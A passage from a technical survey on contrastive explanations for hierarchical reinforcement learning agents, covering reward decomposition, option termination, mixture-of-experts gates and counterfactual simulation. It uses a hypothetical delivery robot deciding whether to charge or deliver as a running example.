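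In a second test, they trained an agent to land a rocket with a reward made up of eight parts, four of which were *shaping* rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. When the agent fired its main engine close to the ground, the minimal sufficient explanation contained the rocket's speed and its distance from the pad. The crash penalty hardly affected the decision, although one would expect avoiding a crash to be the main reason for it. If the robot's designer had added a docking bonus as a separate component, a reward difference could reveal a similar fault, that the robot goes to the charger for the bonus.

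The rocket test also exposed a training error. Some components that could only be penalties had large positive values in the HRA agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that fed back into later updates and grew. A total value would have hidden the error, but the expected penalty for a flat battery clearly should not be positive.

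These case studies were aimed at experts and covered flat policies. Reward decomposition has since become one of the more common approaches in the field, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later works that combine it with other kinds of explanation. Very few of those works involve a hierarchy.

### Decomposed values in a hierarchical agent

The closest work to the robot's case is *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, in which Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) combined drQ with h-DQN, the manager-and-worker design of Kulkarni and colleagues. Their framework gives both levels decomposed values, so in principle it can explain why the manager set one goal rather than another and why the worker took one primitive action rather than another.

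They tested it on a simple navigation task. An agent in an arena of 12 by 12 metres has to visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. It moves north, south, east or west in steps of 25 centimetres, and an obstacle lies on the way to the left-hand place. The reward has two components, one for navigation and one for staying away from the obstacle:

$$R_0 = -10 - (1-i)\,\lVert a-l\rVert - (1-j)\,\lVert a-r\rVert$$

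$$R_1 = -20\,\mathcal{N}(a-o)$$

In these formulas, $a$ is the agent's position, $l$ and $r$ are the left-hand and right-hand places, and $o$ is the obstacle's position. The indicators $i$ and $j$ change from 0 to 1 once the agent has visited $l$ and $r$, respectively. The function $\mathcal{N}$ is bell-shaped and largest at the obstacle, so the penalty grows as the agent approaches it.

Rietz and colleagues first trained a flat agent with these rewards and placed it in the exact centre of the arena, with both places still to visit. It slightly preferred east to west, and the obstacle component was close to zero for every action. This explanation is ambiguous. The agent may have been going to the right-hand place, so the obstacle didn't matter. Or it might have been about to take one step east and then turn back towards the left-hand place, and an observer would then want to know whether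 it had taken the obstacle into account.

They then set $j$ to 1, as if the agent had already visited the right-hand place, and changed nothing else. The obstacle component became noticeably larger. The agent had the same position and the same four actions, but its reasons had changed because it now had a different destination. A flat agent has no explicit goal that an observer can look up.

The hierarchical agent does. Its manager picks one of 121 points on a grid as the next goal, and the worker has ten steps to get there. The worker's navigation reward is $-10 - \lVert a-g \rVert$, where $g$ is the goal, and its obstacle reward is the same as before. Rietz and colleagues compared two states that differed only in the goal:

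- With the obstacle between the agent and its goal, the worker preferred south. The reward difference between south and east showed that it did so to avoid the obstacle, not because south was closer to the goal.
- With the goal somewhere else, the worker preferred east. South was still better for avoiding the obstacle, but its disadvantage for navigation was larger.

The obstacle penalty for going east was ten times greater in the first state than in the second, although the step would have taken the agent to the same position from either state. The difference came from what the worker would do after that step. To interpret a reward difference for a primitive action, we therefore need to know which goal or sub-policy is active. If our robot turns left under CHARGE, we should compare values that assume CHARGE continues.

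Rietz and colleagues' framework makes it possible to explain the choice of one goal over another, the comparison that would matter most for the selector, but their experiment did not produce any such explanations. All their plots compare the worker's primitive actions. The manager's reward was a single number (−10 if the worker missed the goal, −4 if it reached it, +2 for arriving at a place for the first time and +10 for finishing the task), so there were no components to subtract.

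Splitting that reward into its parts would be easy but not enough, because only the worker receives a penalty for approaching the obstacle. Even if the manager's value estimates were fully decomposed, they could not show the obstacle as a reason for choosing one goal over another. At most, they could show that the worker was unlikely to reach the goal in ten steps. The same could happen with the delivery robot if its designer penalised a flat battery in the sub-policies but not in the selector's reward. The selector might learn to avoid DELIVER when the battery is low, because deliveries tend to fail, but the explanation would include only the failed delivery.

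The analysis was entirely qualitative. After both agents reached a running success rate of 100 per cent, Rietz and colleagues interpreted plots from a handful of states. They chose the hierarchy and reward components by hand and left a user study for future work.

### Choosing an object rather than a movement

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, avoid the ambiguity by leaving movements unexplained. Their agent chooses a point in a camera image, and a built-in routine then performs the whole movement there. In one simulation, a robot arm picks up coloured cubes from a table that also holds bowls, and in the other, a drone chooses where to land. Each action is an entire grasp or landing, similar to an option written in advance.

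The arm's reward has two components, shape and colour. It should pick up cubes rather than bowls, and it gets more reward for some colours than for others. In one example, the agent picks a blue cube with a colour value of 0.557 and a shape value of 0.516. A red cube has values of 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube's colour value is 0.54 higher and its shape value is about 0.23 lower, so the agent chose it for its colour.

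Lu and colleagues turn such differences into sentences with a template, or give them to ChatGPT so that a user can ask questions. This step can introduce further mistakes. In their example, the prompt lists a shape difference of −0.09 between the chosen cube and a second blue cube, but the values printed just before it give +0.09. A language model that used the listed difference would describe the chosen cube as worse in both respects.

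The decomposition did not make the arm worse at its task. It chose correctly about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for an ordinary agent that learned from the summed reward. However, each simulation has only one routine, so the agent chooses where to act but not which routine to use. The results therefore apply more directly to "why this parcel rather than that one?" than to "why charge rather than deliver?".

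Lu and colleagues argue that good performance makes the explanations reliable "to a certain extent", but Rietz and colleagues found evidence against relying on this. Their manager converged to almost 100 per cent success, yet the worker's obstacle values kept changing drastically long afterwards. An agent only needs its values to be in the right order to act well, whereas an explanation depends on their sizes. If Rietz and colleagues had stopped training earlier, their agent would have been just as successful, but the explanations would have been different.

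### Why has it not stopped?

So far the foil has been another option at the moment of choice. Now suppose the robot has been charging for a while and its battery is at 70 per cent. In this state, CHARGE is worth 4, DELIVER 5 and RETURN TO DEPOT 2. The robot keeps charging, and the person waiting for the parcel asks why it doesn't stop.

If CHARGE ends only when the battery is full, the correct answer is that the robot has committed to charging until then. The selector has not compared 4 with 5, because under call-and-return it does nothing until the running option ends. Any answer about the benefits of charging would be wrong, because the robot's own value estimate is higher for delivering.

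A minimal sufficient explanation would at least fail in an obvious way here. When the chosen option has the lower total, its advantages add up to less than its disadvantages, so no set of reasons qualifies as $\text{MSX}^+$. At 40 per cent there would be no such warning. CHARGE might well have the highest value there, and the method would produce a sensible list of reasons, even though the robot would still be charging only because its option had not ended.

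For learned termination conditions, values do play a part, but they do so during training. The relevant quantity is the *advantage* of the running option, which compares it with what the selector would get on average by choosing again:

$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - V(s)$$

To see why, recall that an option running on arrival in $s'$ is worth $(1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$. If we raise the termination probability $\beta_o(s')$ slightly, this changes at a rate of $V(s') - Q(s',o)$, which is $-A(s',o)$. The *termination gradient theorem* of Bacon and colleagues adds up this effect over all the states that the agent passes through. With $\vartheta$ for the adjustable parameters of the termination conditions, the gradient of the expected return is

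$$-\sum_{s',o} w(s',o)\, \frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\, A(s',o)$$

where $w$ is a discounted count of how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with option $o$ running. This is why option-critic learns to end options where they are worth less than the selector's average. In a four-room grid world, Bacon and colleagues found that their options came to end mostly near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful.

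We can therefore say that the option tends to end here because, during training, it was usually worth less here than the alternatives. That explanation may not hold for the current values, because Bacon and colleagues update the termination conditions more slowly than the values. And when the option runs, the agent uses only the probability $\beta_o$ to decide whether to end it, so an option may still be running partly by chance. If CHARGE ends with probability 0.1 at each step, it has about a 35 per cent chance of still running ten steps later.

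"Stop" and "deliver instead" are also different foils. The advantage compares the value of CHARGE with the average value of the selector's choices, which can be lower than the value of the best option. If the selector always picks the best option, $V$ is 5 at 70 per cent and the advantage of CHARGE is −1. If it instead picks at random, with probabilities of 0.4 for DELIVER and 0.3 for each of the others, $V$ is 3.8 and the advantage of CHARGE is +0.2. Continuing to charge is then slightly better than stopping and choosing again, even though delivering would be better than either.

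*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) uses a different quantity, the gap between the running option and its best single alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good:

$$y(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

The method uses this gap as a target for how strongly an option should persist. The gap is useful for explanation because it provides a definite foil. We can say that the robot keeps charging because delivering, the next best option, is worth less by a certain amount. At 70 per cent the gap is zero, so we can't give this explanation.

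Advantages near zero are a weak basis for any explanation. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that noise in the value estimates is enough to make another option look better, and that this often ends options for no good reason during training. It is one cause of the shrinking options described earlier. To avoid this, Harutyunyan and colleagues train the termination condition to make each option's final state as predictable as possible, rather than to increase reward. They do this by minimising the entropy of the states in which the option ends, while the sub-policies still learn from reward.

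With such an agent, an option stops in a particular state because training concentrated its endings in a few states that the agent visits often. Value estimates can't explain why it stopped there, because whether another option was worth more at the time doesn't directly affect when it stops.

### Agents that may change their mind

Some agents do compare values while an option is running. Sutton and colleagues considered an agent that interrupts its option in any state where $Q(s,o) < V(s)$. They proved in their *interruption theorem* that the interrupting policy has at least as high a value as the original in every state, and a strictly higher value in every state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption.

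The two agents behave identically until the interruption. Then one continues with a value of $Q(s,o)$, while the other switches to something worth $V(s)$, which is more. So interrupting once and then behaving as before is an improvement, and the same reasoning applies to every later interruption.

In one of their examples, an agent travels through seven landmarks, with an option for walking straight to each. It took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before turning to the next, and 474 when it could interrupt an option partway. The shortest possible route took 425. If we ask why the interrupting agent turned off before reaching a landmark, the correct answer is a comparison of values.

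Suppose the delivery robot has the same ability and its values at 70 per cent are split into delivery, flat battery and time. DELIVER is (8, −2, −1) and CHARGE is (6.5, −0.3, −2.2). The robot would leave the charger, and the reward difference in favour of delivering is (+1.5, −1.7, +1.2). This time neither delivery nor time alone outweighs the battery's disadvantage of 1.7, so $\text{MSX}^+$ contains both, which total 2.7. Without time, the total would be 1.5, which is less than the battery's 1.7, so the battery forms $\text{MSX}^-$. The robot left because delivering the parcel sooner and wasting less time together outweighed the remaining danger of a flat battery.

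Sutton and colleagues' comparison uses values that assume the agent will follow each option to its end. The agent does use these values to decide when to interrupt an option, but they are poor predictions of its return. They are too low, because an agent that interrupts will do better than one that follows every option to its end.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two losses that come from commitment. An agent loses something by sticking to an option when a better one becomes available, which they call *execution suboptimality*. It can also lose something because its selector learned to make choices for an agent that commits, which they call *policy suboptimality*. They constructed a grid world with a reward of −1 per step in which both losses are visible:

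| | Agent keeps each option until it ends | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Selector optimal for keeping options | −12 | −11 |
| Selector optimal for choosing again | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first selector choose again at every step saves one step on average. Retraining it to choose this way saves three more. The selector in the second row does worst of all if the agent has to stay with each sub-policy it chooses, because its choices depend on the agent being able to switch later.

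These figures show that commitment can affect the *initial* choice as well as what happens afterwards. Suppose the robot has a half-charged battery and delivers rather than charges. It may do so because CHARGE would keep it at the charger until the battery was full. A robot that could leave at any time might have charged for a few minutes first. In the reward difference, this would appear as a large time penalty for CHARGE, and a reader would need to know how the robot executes its options to understand where that penalty came from.

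Liu and Jing also proved that in a two-level hierarchy, an agent whose selector is optimal for its current way of acting never does worse by choosing again at every step. Deeper hierarchies need an extra condition on which subtasks each level can call, and the paper gives a counterexample where choosing again from the top makes the agent do worse. If the two-level robot's values are accurate and its reward accounts for any downside of switching, "it keeps charging because commitment earns more reward" is not a valid explanation.

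A better reason for commitment is that it helps the agent learn. In a four-room grid world with eight options and some random movement, Liu and Jing's option-critic agents needed 28.9 steps on average when they kept their options, and 23.4 when the same agents chose again at every step. Agents that kept their options while exploring, but whose selectors learned as if they would choose again at every step, needed 16.8. Agents that chose again at every step from the start of training did worse. So the robot may keep charging at 70 per cent because of behaviour that was useful only while it was learning.

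Learned termination conditions don't always make much difference to performance. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) compared option-critic agents with matched agents that had to choose a new option after every primitive action. In one comparison, both improved almost identically as the number of options grew, with expected steps falling from about 960 to 117 for the option-critic agents and 123 for the matched agents. In such cases, we should be careful not to assume that an option ended when it did for a reason.

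### How far can we trust the estimates?

An option value is based on the assumption that the selector goes on choosing as usual once the option ends. The −6 for a flat battery under DELIVER is therefore a forecast for a robot that carries on by itself after the handover, and it doesn't apply if a caretaker would have taken the robot straight to the charger. The value also depends on how good the sub-policy is. If DELIVER has a low value because its route to the recipient is needlessly long, "the battery would have run out" is true of this DELIVER but wouldn't be true of a better one.

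Rietz and colleagues also point out that a small penalty component can mean either that the agent has learned to avoid the danger or that it has not yet learned that the danger exists. If the battery component of DELIVER were close to zero, we could not tell from the number alone whether the robot had planned for its battery or had not yet learned that the battery can run flat. They conclude that value functions are "poor candidates for explanations", even though their own method relies on them.

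Contrastive explanations have a further weakness, because they need a value for the foil (the option the agent did not choose) as well as the fact. If the agent rarely chooses the foil in such states, it has little experience from which to estimate the foil's value, so that estimate is less reliable than the one for the fact. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that accurate values for unchosen actions require a lot of exploration, and their convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action indefinitely.

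Hierarchies offer a partial remedy. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the value of an option without running it, provided that it takes primitive actions that the option would also have taken. In their four-room example, an agent that moved at random learned the values of its hallway options without selecting any of them. The delivery robot could likewise learn about DELIVER while running CHARGE, as long as both sub-policies would drive down the same corridor. But this overlap ends where the two routes separate, before the stretch where a robot with a low battery would get stranded. Simulating DELIVER from the same state would be a more direct check.

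An estimate can also be wrong and still be the reason for the choice. Suppose the −6 is left over from early training, when the robot drove badly, and the robot could now deliver the parcel and get back with power to spare. The explanation "It would have run out of power" would then be false, but "It chose to charge because it estimated a high risk of running out of power" would still be true, provided that the selector uses these values, which some selectors do not.

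## What can be read from a gate that selects among sub-policies?

A gate's scores alone determine which sub-policy acts, so the gate does not need to estimate values. If the formula for the scores is simple enough, we can work out exactly why the gate chose one sub-policy over another.

### Top-1 and soft gates

A *top-1* gate gives full control to the sub-policy with the highest score. A *soft* gate blends what the sub-policies propose, using the exponential weights given earlier. A *top-$k$* gate blends only the $k$ sub-policies with the highest scores.

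With a top-1 gate, sub-policy $i$ beat sub-policy $j$ because $S_i - S_j$ was positive. This is more informative when the scores are linear, so that each is a weighted sum of the input features $x_f$:

$$S_i = \sum_f \theta_{if}\, x_f, \qquad S_i - S_j = \sum_f (\theta_{if} - \theta_{jf})\, x_f$$

Each term of the difference between the gate scores is one feature's contribution to the contrast, and the terms add up to the whole margin. A feature that has the same weight in both scores cancels out, however large the weight. The reward differences of Juozapaitis and colleagues have the same form, but they consist of forecasts, which can be wrong. The difference between gate scores involves no forecast, because it is the calculation that determined the choice.

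For a soft gate, the same difference is exactly $\ln(w_i / w_j)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. It explains why CHARGE got, say, twice the weight of DELIVER, but not what the robot did as a result.

According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a theoretical work on prediction rather than control, top-1 gating works well if each region of the input space has one clearly best expert, or sub-policy. Soft gating is necessary where the best answer is a mixture of experts.

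Top-1 gates are the easiest to explain, but they can be harder to train and may perform worse. In *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) trained agents on three simplified Atari games at once. A soft gate did about as well as a hand-coded gate that reserved one expert for each game, but a learned top-1 gate did worse. They suspect that the top-1 gate's rigid assignments make good routing hard to learn.

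### A gate designed to be readable

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning agent with a linear top-1 gate and eight experts. The experts are also linear, so each motor command is a weighted sum of the observations. The gate and the experts learn together through Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. An ordinary neural network estimates values during training, but the finished agent doesn't use it.

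Left alone, such a gate may send nearly everything to a few experts. Vincze and colleagues counter this with two penalties. One measures how unevenly the gate's preferences fall across the experts in a batch of states, and the other how unevenly the experts would be selected if the scores were slightly noisy. Both have the form

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation across experts}}{\text{mean across experts}}\right)^2$$

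which is zero when all eight experts get an equal share. These load-balancing terms can also tilt individual choices, so a high score need not mean that the expert was the best one for the task.

The agent was tested on six simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics engine, with ten training runs of a million steps each and 100 test episodes per run. The table shows average returns. "Best readable baseline" is the best of up to three earlier methods. Two of these evolve small programs. The third, from *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020), is a mixture of 40 experts that compares the current state with prototype states taken from recorded runs.

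| Task | SMoSE | Best readable baseline | SAC network with about as many parameters | Large SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 1,090 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,005 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 2,211 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 6,389 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −58.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 280 | 72 | 69 |

SMoSE beat the interpretable baselines on five of six tasks, though Vincze and colleagues read the baselines' returns off plots in the original papers. Their table lists identical figures for the 40-expert method on Ant and HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error. Compared with the large network, which has at least about 70,000 parameters, SMoSE came close on Walker2d but fell far behind on Ant and HalfCheetah.

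SMoSE clearly failed on Swimmer, where one of the evolved programs scored about six times as much. Vincze and colleagues point out that every agent trained with SAC did badly there, so the training algorithm is probably part of the problem. But a neural network with only as many parameters as SMoSE uses for a single decision still scored 59, so the linear design seems to have lowered the score too.

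Performance usually improved with more experts. On Hopper, the average return rose from 2,816 with eight experts to 3,329 with 32. Vincze and colleagues kept eight because more experts take more effort to interpret. That effort grows quickly for contrastive questions, since eight experts make 28 pairs to compare and 32 make 496.

### Working through a choice

Reacher is an arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. Vincze and colleagues published approximate scores for all eight experts. Four of them are:

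$$S_1 = 2.7y - 5.6\Delta_y$$
$$S_2 = -3.5y + 8.3\Delta_y$$
$$S_3 = 3.9y - 5.8\Delta_y$$
$$S_4 = 4.1y + 2.1\Delta_x - 6.0\Delta_y$$

Here $y$ is the target's vertical coordinate, and $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ are the fingertip's coordinates minus the target's. In a made-up example state, $y = 0.10$ and $\Delta_x = \Delta_y = -0.05$, so the fingertip is below and to the left of the target. Expert 3 wins with a score of 0.68, followed by Expert 4 with 0.605, Expert 1 with 0.55 and Expert 6, whose score is $-2.6\Delta_x - 4.0\Delta_y$, with 0.33. The other four scores are negative.

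Subtracting the scores term by term gives a different reason for each foil:

| Why Expert 3 rather than... | From $y$ | From $\Delta_x$ | From $\Delta_y$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1? | +0.12 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.13 |
| Expert 4? | −0.02 | +0.105 | −0.01 | 0.075 |
| Expert 6? | +0.39 | −0.13 | +0.09 | 0.35 |

Expert 3 beat Expert 1 because the target was high up. It beat Expert 4 because the fingertip was to the left of the target, which lowered Expert 4's score. The leftward position favored Expert 6 over Expert 3, but the height of the target outweighed it. The formula for Expert 3's own score, $S_3$, does not include $\Delta_x$, so someone who looked only at that formula would miss the effect of the leftward position.

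Comparing scores also corrects mistakes that are easy to make when reading each score alone. Since $S_3 - S_1 = 1.2y - 0.2\Delta_y$, the gate prefers Expert 3 to Expert 1 when $y$ is large and positive, and the preference usually reverses when $y$ is large and negative. Vincze and colleagues write that the gate prefers Expert 3 to Expert 1 when $y$ has a high magnitude, which overlooks the sign of $y$.

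They also describe the conditions under which the gate calls Expert 7, whose score is $-2.5y + 6.4\Delta_y$, but by the published scores it never does. To be selected, Expert 7 would have to outscore Expert 8 ($-2.6y + 10.3\Delta_y$), which requires $\Delta_y < 0.03y$; Expert 2, which requires $\Delta_y < 0.53y$; and Expert 1, which requires $\Delta_y > 0.43y$. No values of $y$ and $\Delta_y$ satisfy all three conditions. A reader can therefore learn what raises a sub-policy's score from that score alone, but has to compare it with the other scores to learn when the gate selects that sub-policy.

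We can use the margins to find what would have changed the choice, but with more than two experts we have to compare all of them. If the fingertip had been only 0.01 to the left of the target, Expert 4 would have won by 0.689 to 0.68. With $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$ unchanged, Expert 1 would overtake Expert 3 only if $y$ fell below about −0.01, and by then Expert 6 would have overtaken both. So although Expert 3 beat Expert 1 because the target was high up, lowering the target would not have made Expert 1 act in this state.

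How a margin divides into reasons depends partly on how we describe the state. The fingertip's height is $y + \Delta_y$, so we could express the contrast with Expert 1 just as exactly in terms of the fingertip's height and the target's height. The total would still be 0.13, but the target's share would rise from 0.12 to 0.14 and the fingertip's height would count slightly against Expert 3.

The scores are approximate because the published formulas are rounded and omit small weights, including those on the sines and cosines of the arm's angles. A sine or cosine can be as large as 1, ten times the value of $y$ in the example, so an omitted weight of 0.1 could shift a score by more than Expert 3's margin over Expert 4. The parameter counts for Reacher also give 12 gate weights per expert for 11 inputs, which suggests that each score has a constant term that the formulas leave out. Explaining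 a real choice therefore requires the full set of weights.

### Why the winner's score does not give its purpose

Most of the terms in Expert 3's motor commands push the fingertip away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that this "likely builds momentum" for other experts to use in later steps. If they are right, the purpose of choosing Expert 3 is to build momentum, but the score difference does not show this because the gate's calculation involves only the positions of the target and the fingertip.

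The same would be true of the delivery robot. A linear gate could show that CHARGE beat DELIVER because the battery was at 12 per cent, but not that the robot would otherwise have got stranded, because the gate does not represent what happens next. Outcomes like that one changed the gate's weights during training, but the finished gate holds only the weights. "Because the battery was low" may be enough for the person waiting for the parcel, since people know what low batteries lead to, but "because $y$ was 0.10" needs further explanation.

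Researchers often try to infer each expert's purpose from when the gate selects it. In *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026), maps of the gate's probabilities line up with phases of the task, and similar experts are active in corresponding phases of two different tasks. In *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs*, Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy by imitation, with a gate that picks an expert once for each short sequence of actions. They found one expert that carried grasped objects to their destination, one that let go and pulled back, and one that grasped objects with thin handles. Six of the 16 experts were largely unused.

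Such labels are an observer's summary that the gate doesn't use, and Shah and colleagues report that experts sometimes behave in ways that don't fit them. To check that the experts really differed, they overrode the gate and put other experts in control at the same point. In one case, one expert moved away from a mug that two others grasped. If all three had grasped it, the gate's scores would have explained which expert was active but not why the robot reached for the mug.

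A gate's choices can be easier to explain in ordinary terms if its inputs are already meaningful. *BlendRL* (2024) describes a gate that blends a neural policy with a policy of logic rules. The gate is itself made of weighted logic rules, which a language model wrote. In the game Kangaroo, one of these rules favours the neural policy when a monkey is close to the player. "A monkey was close" is easier to understand than a sum of coordinates, but it doesn't explain what the choice was meant to achieve.

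### When the gate is deep

A linear gate that reads raw observations is unusual. In *Discovery of skill switching criteria for learning agile quadruped locomotion* (2025), the gate for a four-legged robot has two hidden layers of 256 units each. The gate in *SAC-MoE* (2025) scores encoded inputs rather than the raw observation, and the gate used by Shah and colleagues reads a summary produced by a large vision-language network.

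Subtracting two scores from a deep gate still gives an exact margin, but the margin no longer divides neatly among the inputs. The effect of the battery reading can depend on the robot's position, the parcel and everything else the gate receives. Without fixed weights to subtract, any split among the inputs depends on a further method, such as feature attribution. A linear final layer doesn't solve this, because it only lets us divide the margin exactly among the features that enter that layer, and nobody has named those features.

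One way to explain a gate's choices is to fit a simpler model to them. Vincze and colleagues do this even though their gate is already linear, because a decision tree is easier to read than a list of weights. They label each state stored during training with the expert that the gate selects, then fit one tree per expert. For Reacher, each tree has a depth of three, so classifying a state takes at most three yes-or-no tests.

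Each tree distinguishes one expert from the other seven together, whereas a contrastive explanation must distinguish it from one particular alternative. The tests in Expert 3's tree, for example, may be ones that rule out Experts 2 and 8, which win in very different states, and have little to do with what separates Expert 3 from Expert 1. The eight trees are also not constrained to be consistent with each other, so two trees may each predict their own expert in the same state, or none of the eight may.

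*REALM* (2026), a method for prediction rather than control, avoids this problem. It fits a single linear classifier that scores all the groups to which a gate can assign a case. Subtracting one group's coefficients from another's gives a pairwise contrast, as in SMoSE. The contrast is exact for the classifier, but the classifier only approximates the gate, so when their choices differ, the contrast explains a choice the gate did not make.

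### When several sub-policies act at once

Suppose a soft gate gives CHARGE a weight of 0.6 and DELIVER 0.4 at a junction. CHARGE proposes steering fully left (−1) and DELIVER fully right (+1). The weighted average is −0.2, so the robot drives almost straight on, which neither sub-policy proposed. "CHARGE outscored DELIVER because the battery was low" is true of the weights but doesn't explain why the robot drove almost straight on.

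The weights can also mislead about which sub-policy determines the action. If a sub-policy with a weight of 0.8 outputs a command of 1 and another with a weight of 0.2 outputs −10, the combined command is −1.2, and the sub-policy with the smaller weight determines its direction. To explain the action, we would need to report each weight multiplied by its sub-policy's output.

Close scores make it harder to attribute an action to one expert when the gate is soft. If SMoSE's gate were soft, the published scores in the Reacher example would give Expert 3 about 21 per cent of the weight, Expert 4 about 20 per cent and Expert 1 about 19 per cent. Under top-1 gating, Expert 3 gets all the weight. The margins and the reasons for them are the same in both designs, but a single expert is responsible for what the arm does only under top-1 gating.

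Several later reinforcement learning agents for robots blend their experts' outputs. *CMoE* (2026) weights the experts' outputs with a soft gate and sums them to control a walking humanoid. SAC-MoE blends the highest-scoring experts, and the paper presents this as an advantage over switching because the agent can compose behaviours. *Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (2026) uses a linear gate applied directly to the observation, as SMoSE does, in a four-legged robot that walks in a commanded direction. The gate's values follow that direction, so an observer can see what the gate responds to. But because the robot sums its experts' outputs, it doesn't pick one expert over another, and we can explain only why an expert's contribution grew.

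### Options that attend to different features

Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, make the options themselves easier to read. Their agent extends option-critic, so its selector compares option values. Each option $o$ also learns a mask $h_o$ of numbers between 0 and 1, which multiplies the observation feature by feature:

$$x_o = h_o \odot x$$

The option's value, sub-policy and termination condition all use the masked observation $x_o$. Training adjusts the masks to increase the return and to make them differ from one another, so that the options specialise.

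A mask is useful for contrastive explanation because of the features it excludes. If the mask for DELIVER set the battery reading to zero in every state, the battery could not affect the value of DELIVER. A low battery could then favour CHARGE over DELIVER only by raising the value of CHARGE. A mask doesn't show whether a feature it lets through raises or lowers the value, or by how much, so it only narrows down the possible reasons.

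In a four-room grid world with four options, the observation is the agent's current cell, so each mask is a map of where its option pays attention. In Chunduru and Precup's example, the options divided the grid between them, while ordinary option-critic used one option 88 per cent of the time. Over ten runs, one option's mask clearly dominated in about 68 per cent of the cells. Where an option's mask is zero, the option receives a blank observation, so it can't tell those cells apart and has to give them all the same value.

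Chunduru and Precup present the masks as a guide to where each option runs, almost like learned initiation sets. The evidence is mixed. An option whose mask value was below 0.01 still ran with a probability of 0.17. They regard this as low, but choosing among four options at random would give 0.25.

On Atari games, the masks apply to a neural network's learned features, and each of the two options attends to about a fifth of them. In Seaquest, one option "appears to focus on" the fish and divers, and the other seems to focus on the oxygen bar and on new objects at the edges of the screen. These descriptions come from watching the agent play, because the masked features have no names. The Atari masks also change with the screen, so a feature that a mask blocks can still affect the option by changing the mask.

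Attention can also apply to the list of options. Nica, Khetarpal and Precup (2022), in *The Paradox of Choice*, trained a network to predict how likely and how soon each option would reach its subgoal. With *soft* attention, the agent favours promising options but keeps them all available. With *hard* attention, it removes every option whose prediction falls below a threshold, and the selector chooses among the rest.

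The selector could not have chosen a removed option, just as it could not have chosen an option whose initiation set excludes the current state. If the robot had dropped DELIVER from the list because the recipient's door was too far away, the explanation would report the gap between DELIVER's prediction and the threshold.

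## What would have happened if the other sub-policy had run?

The robot's value estimates are forecasts that may be wrong, and a gate's scores aren't forecasts. With a simulator, we can run DELIVER from the state in which the selector picked CHARGE and see what would have happened. We can then give the person waiting for the parcel an explanation in terms of delays and flat batteries instead of scores.

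Researchers have developed and tested most methods of this kind on flat policies. The foil is often easier to obtain in a hierarchy, because it is a sub-policy that the agent already has.

### Running both options from the same state

For the question "Why CHARGE rather than DELIVER?", the procedure is as follows:

1. Restore the state in which the selector made its choice, including anything the agent was remembering.
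2. Put DELIVER in control instead of CHARGE.
3. Let DELIVER run until its termination condition ends it, with a time limit in case the robot gets stuck.
4. Return control to the selector and let the robot carry on as usual.
5. Restore the state again and do the same with CHARGE.
6. Repeat both runs with many random seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's chance events.
7. Compare the outcomes in terms the questioner knows.

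Both options should run with the same random seeds so that, as far as possible, the same corridors are closed in both runs. Otherwise DELIVER might look worse only by chance.

Suppose we run each option 100 times. When the robot starts with DELIVER, the parcel arrives after about 6 minutes, but in 58 runs the robot runs out of power on the way back. When it starts with CHARGE, the parcel arrives after about 50 minutes and the robot runs out of power in 3 runs. The robot's explanation could then be, "If I had delivered your parcel first, you would have had it 44 minutes sooner, but I would probably have got stranded on the way back."

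If the runs are long enough, the average discounted return of the DELIVER runs also estimates $Q(s,\text{DELIVER})$, because step 4 matches the definition of an option value. We can use this average to check the robot's own estimate. If the robot expects a large penalty for a flat battery but the battery runs flat in only 2 of the 100 simulated deliveries, its estimate is probably wrong, though it may still be the reason for the choice.

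Estimating the chance of a rare outcome takes many runs. If the robot never runs out of power in 20 simulated deliveries, its true chance of doing so on any one delivery could still be as high as 14 per cent, since at that rate it would get through all 20 without running out about one time in twenty.

Restoring the state can be the hardest step. For the delivery robot, the state includes the battery level, the position of the parcel, which doors are open and where people are walking. All of this has to be restored as it was when the selector chose CHARGE, rather than when someone asked about the choice. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, applied explanation methods to a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme and had to add a function to reset the simulator to any intermediate state. Their search-based methods,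 which look for a reachable state where the agent would have chosen differently, took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation on average, which is a long wait for someone standing next to a robot.

### Who acts after the foil ends?

To answer "Why didn't you deliver my parcel first?", we can sensibly let the selector take over after DELIVER. But if the person meant "Why don't you make deliveries all afternoon?", we should put DELIVER back in control whenever it can start, and the robot would then get stranded more often.

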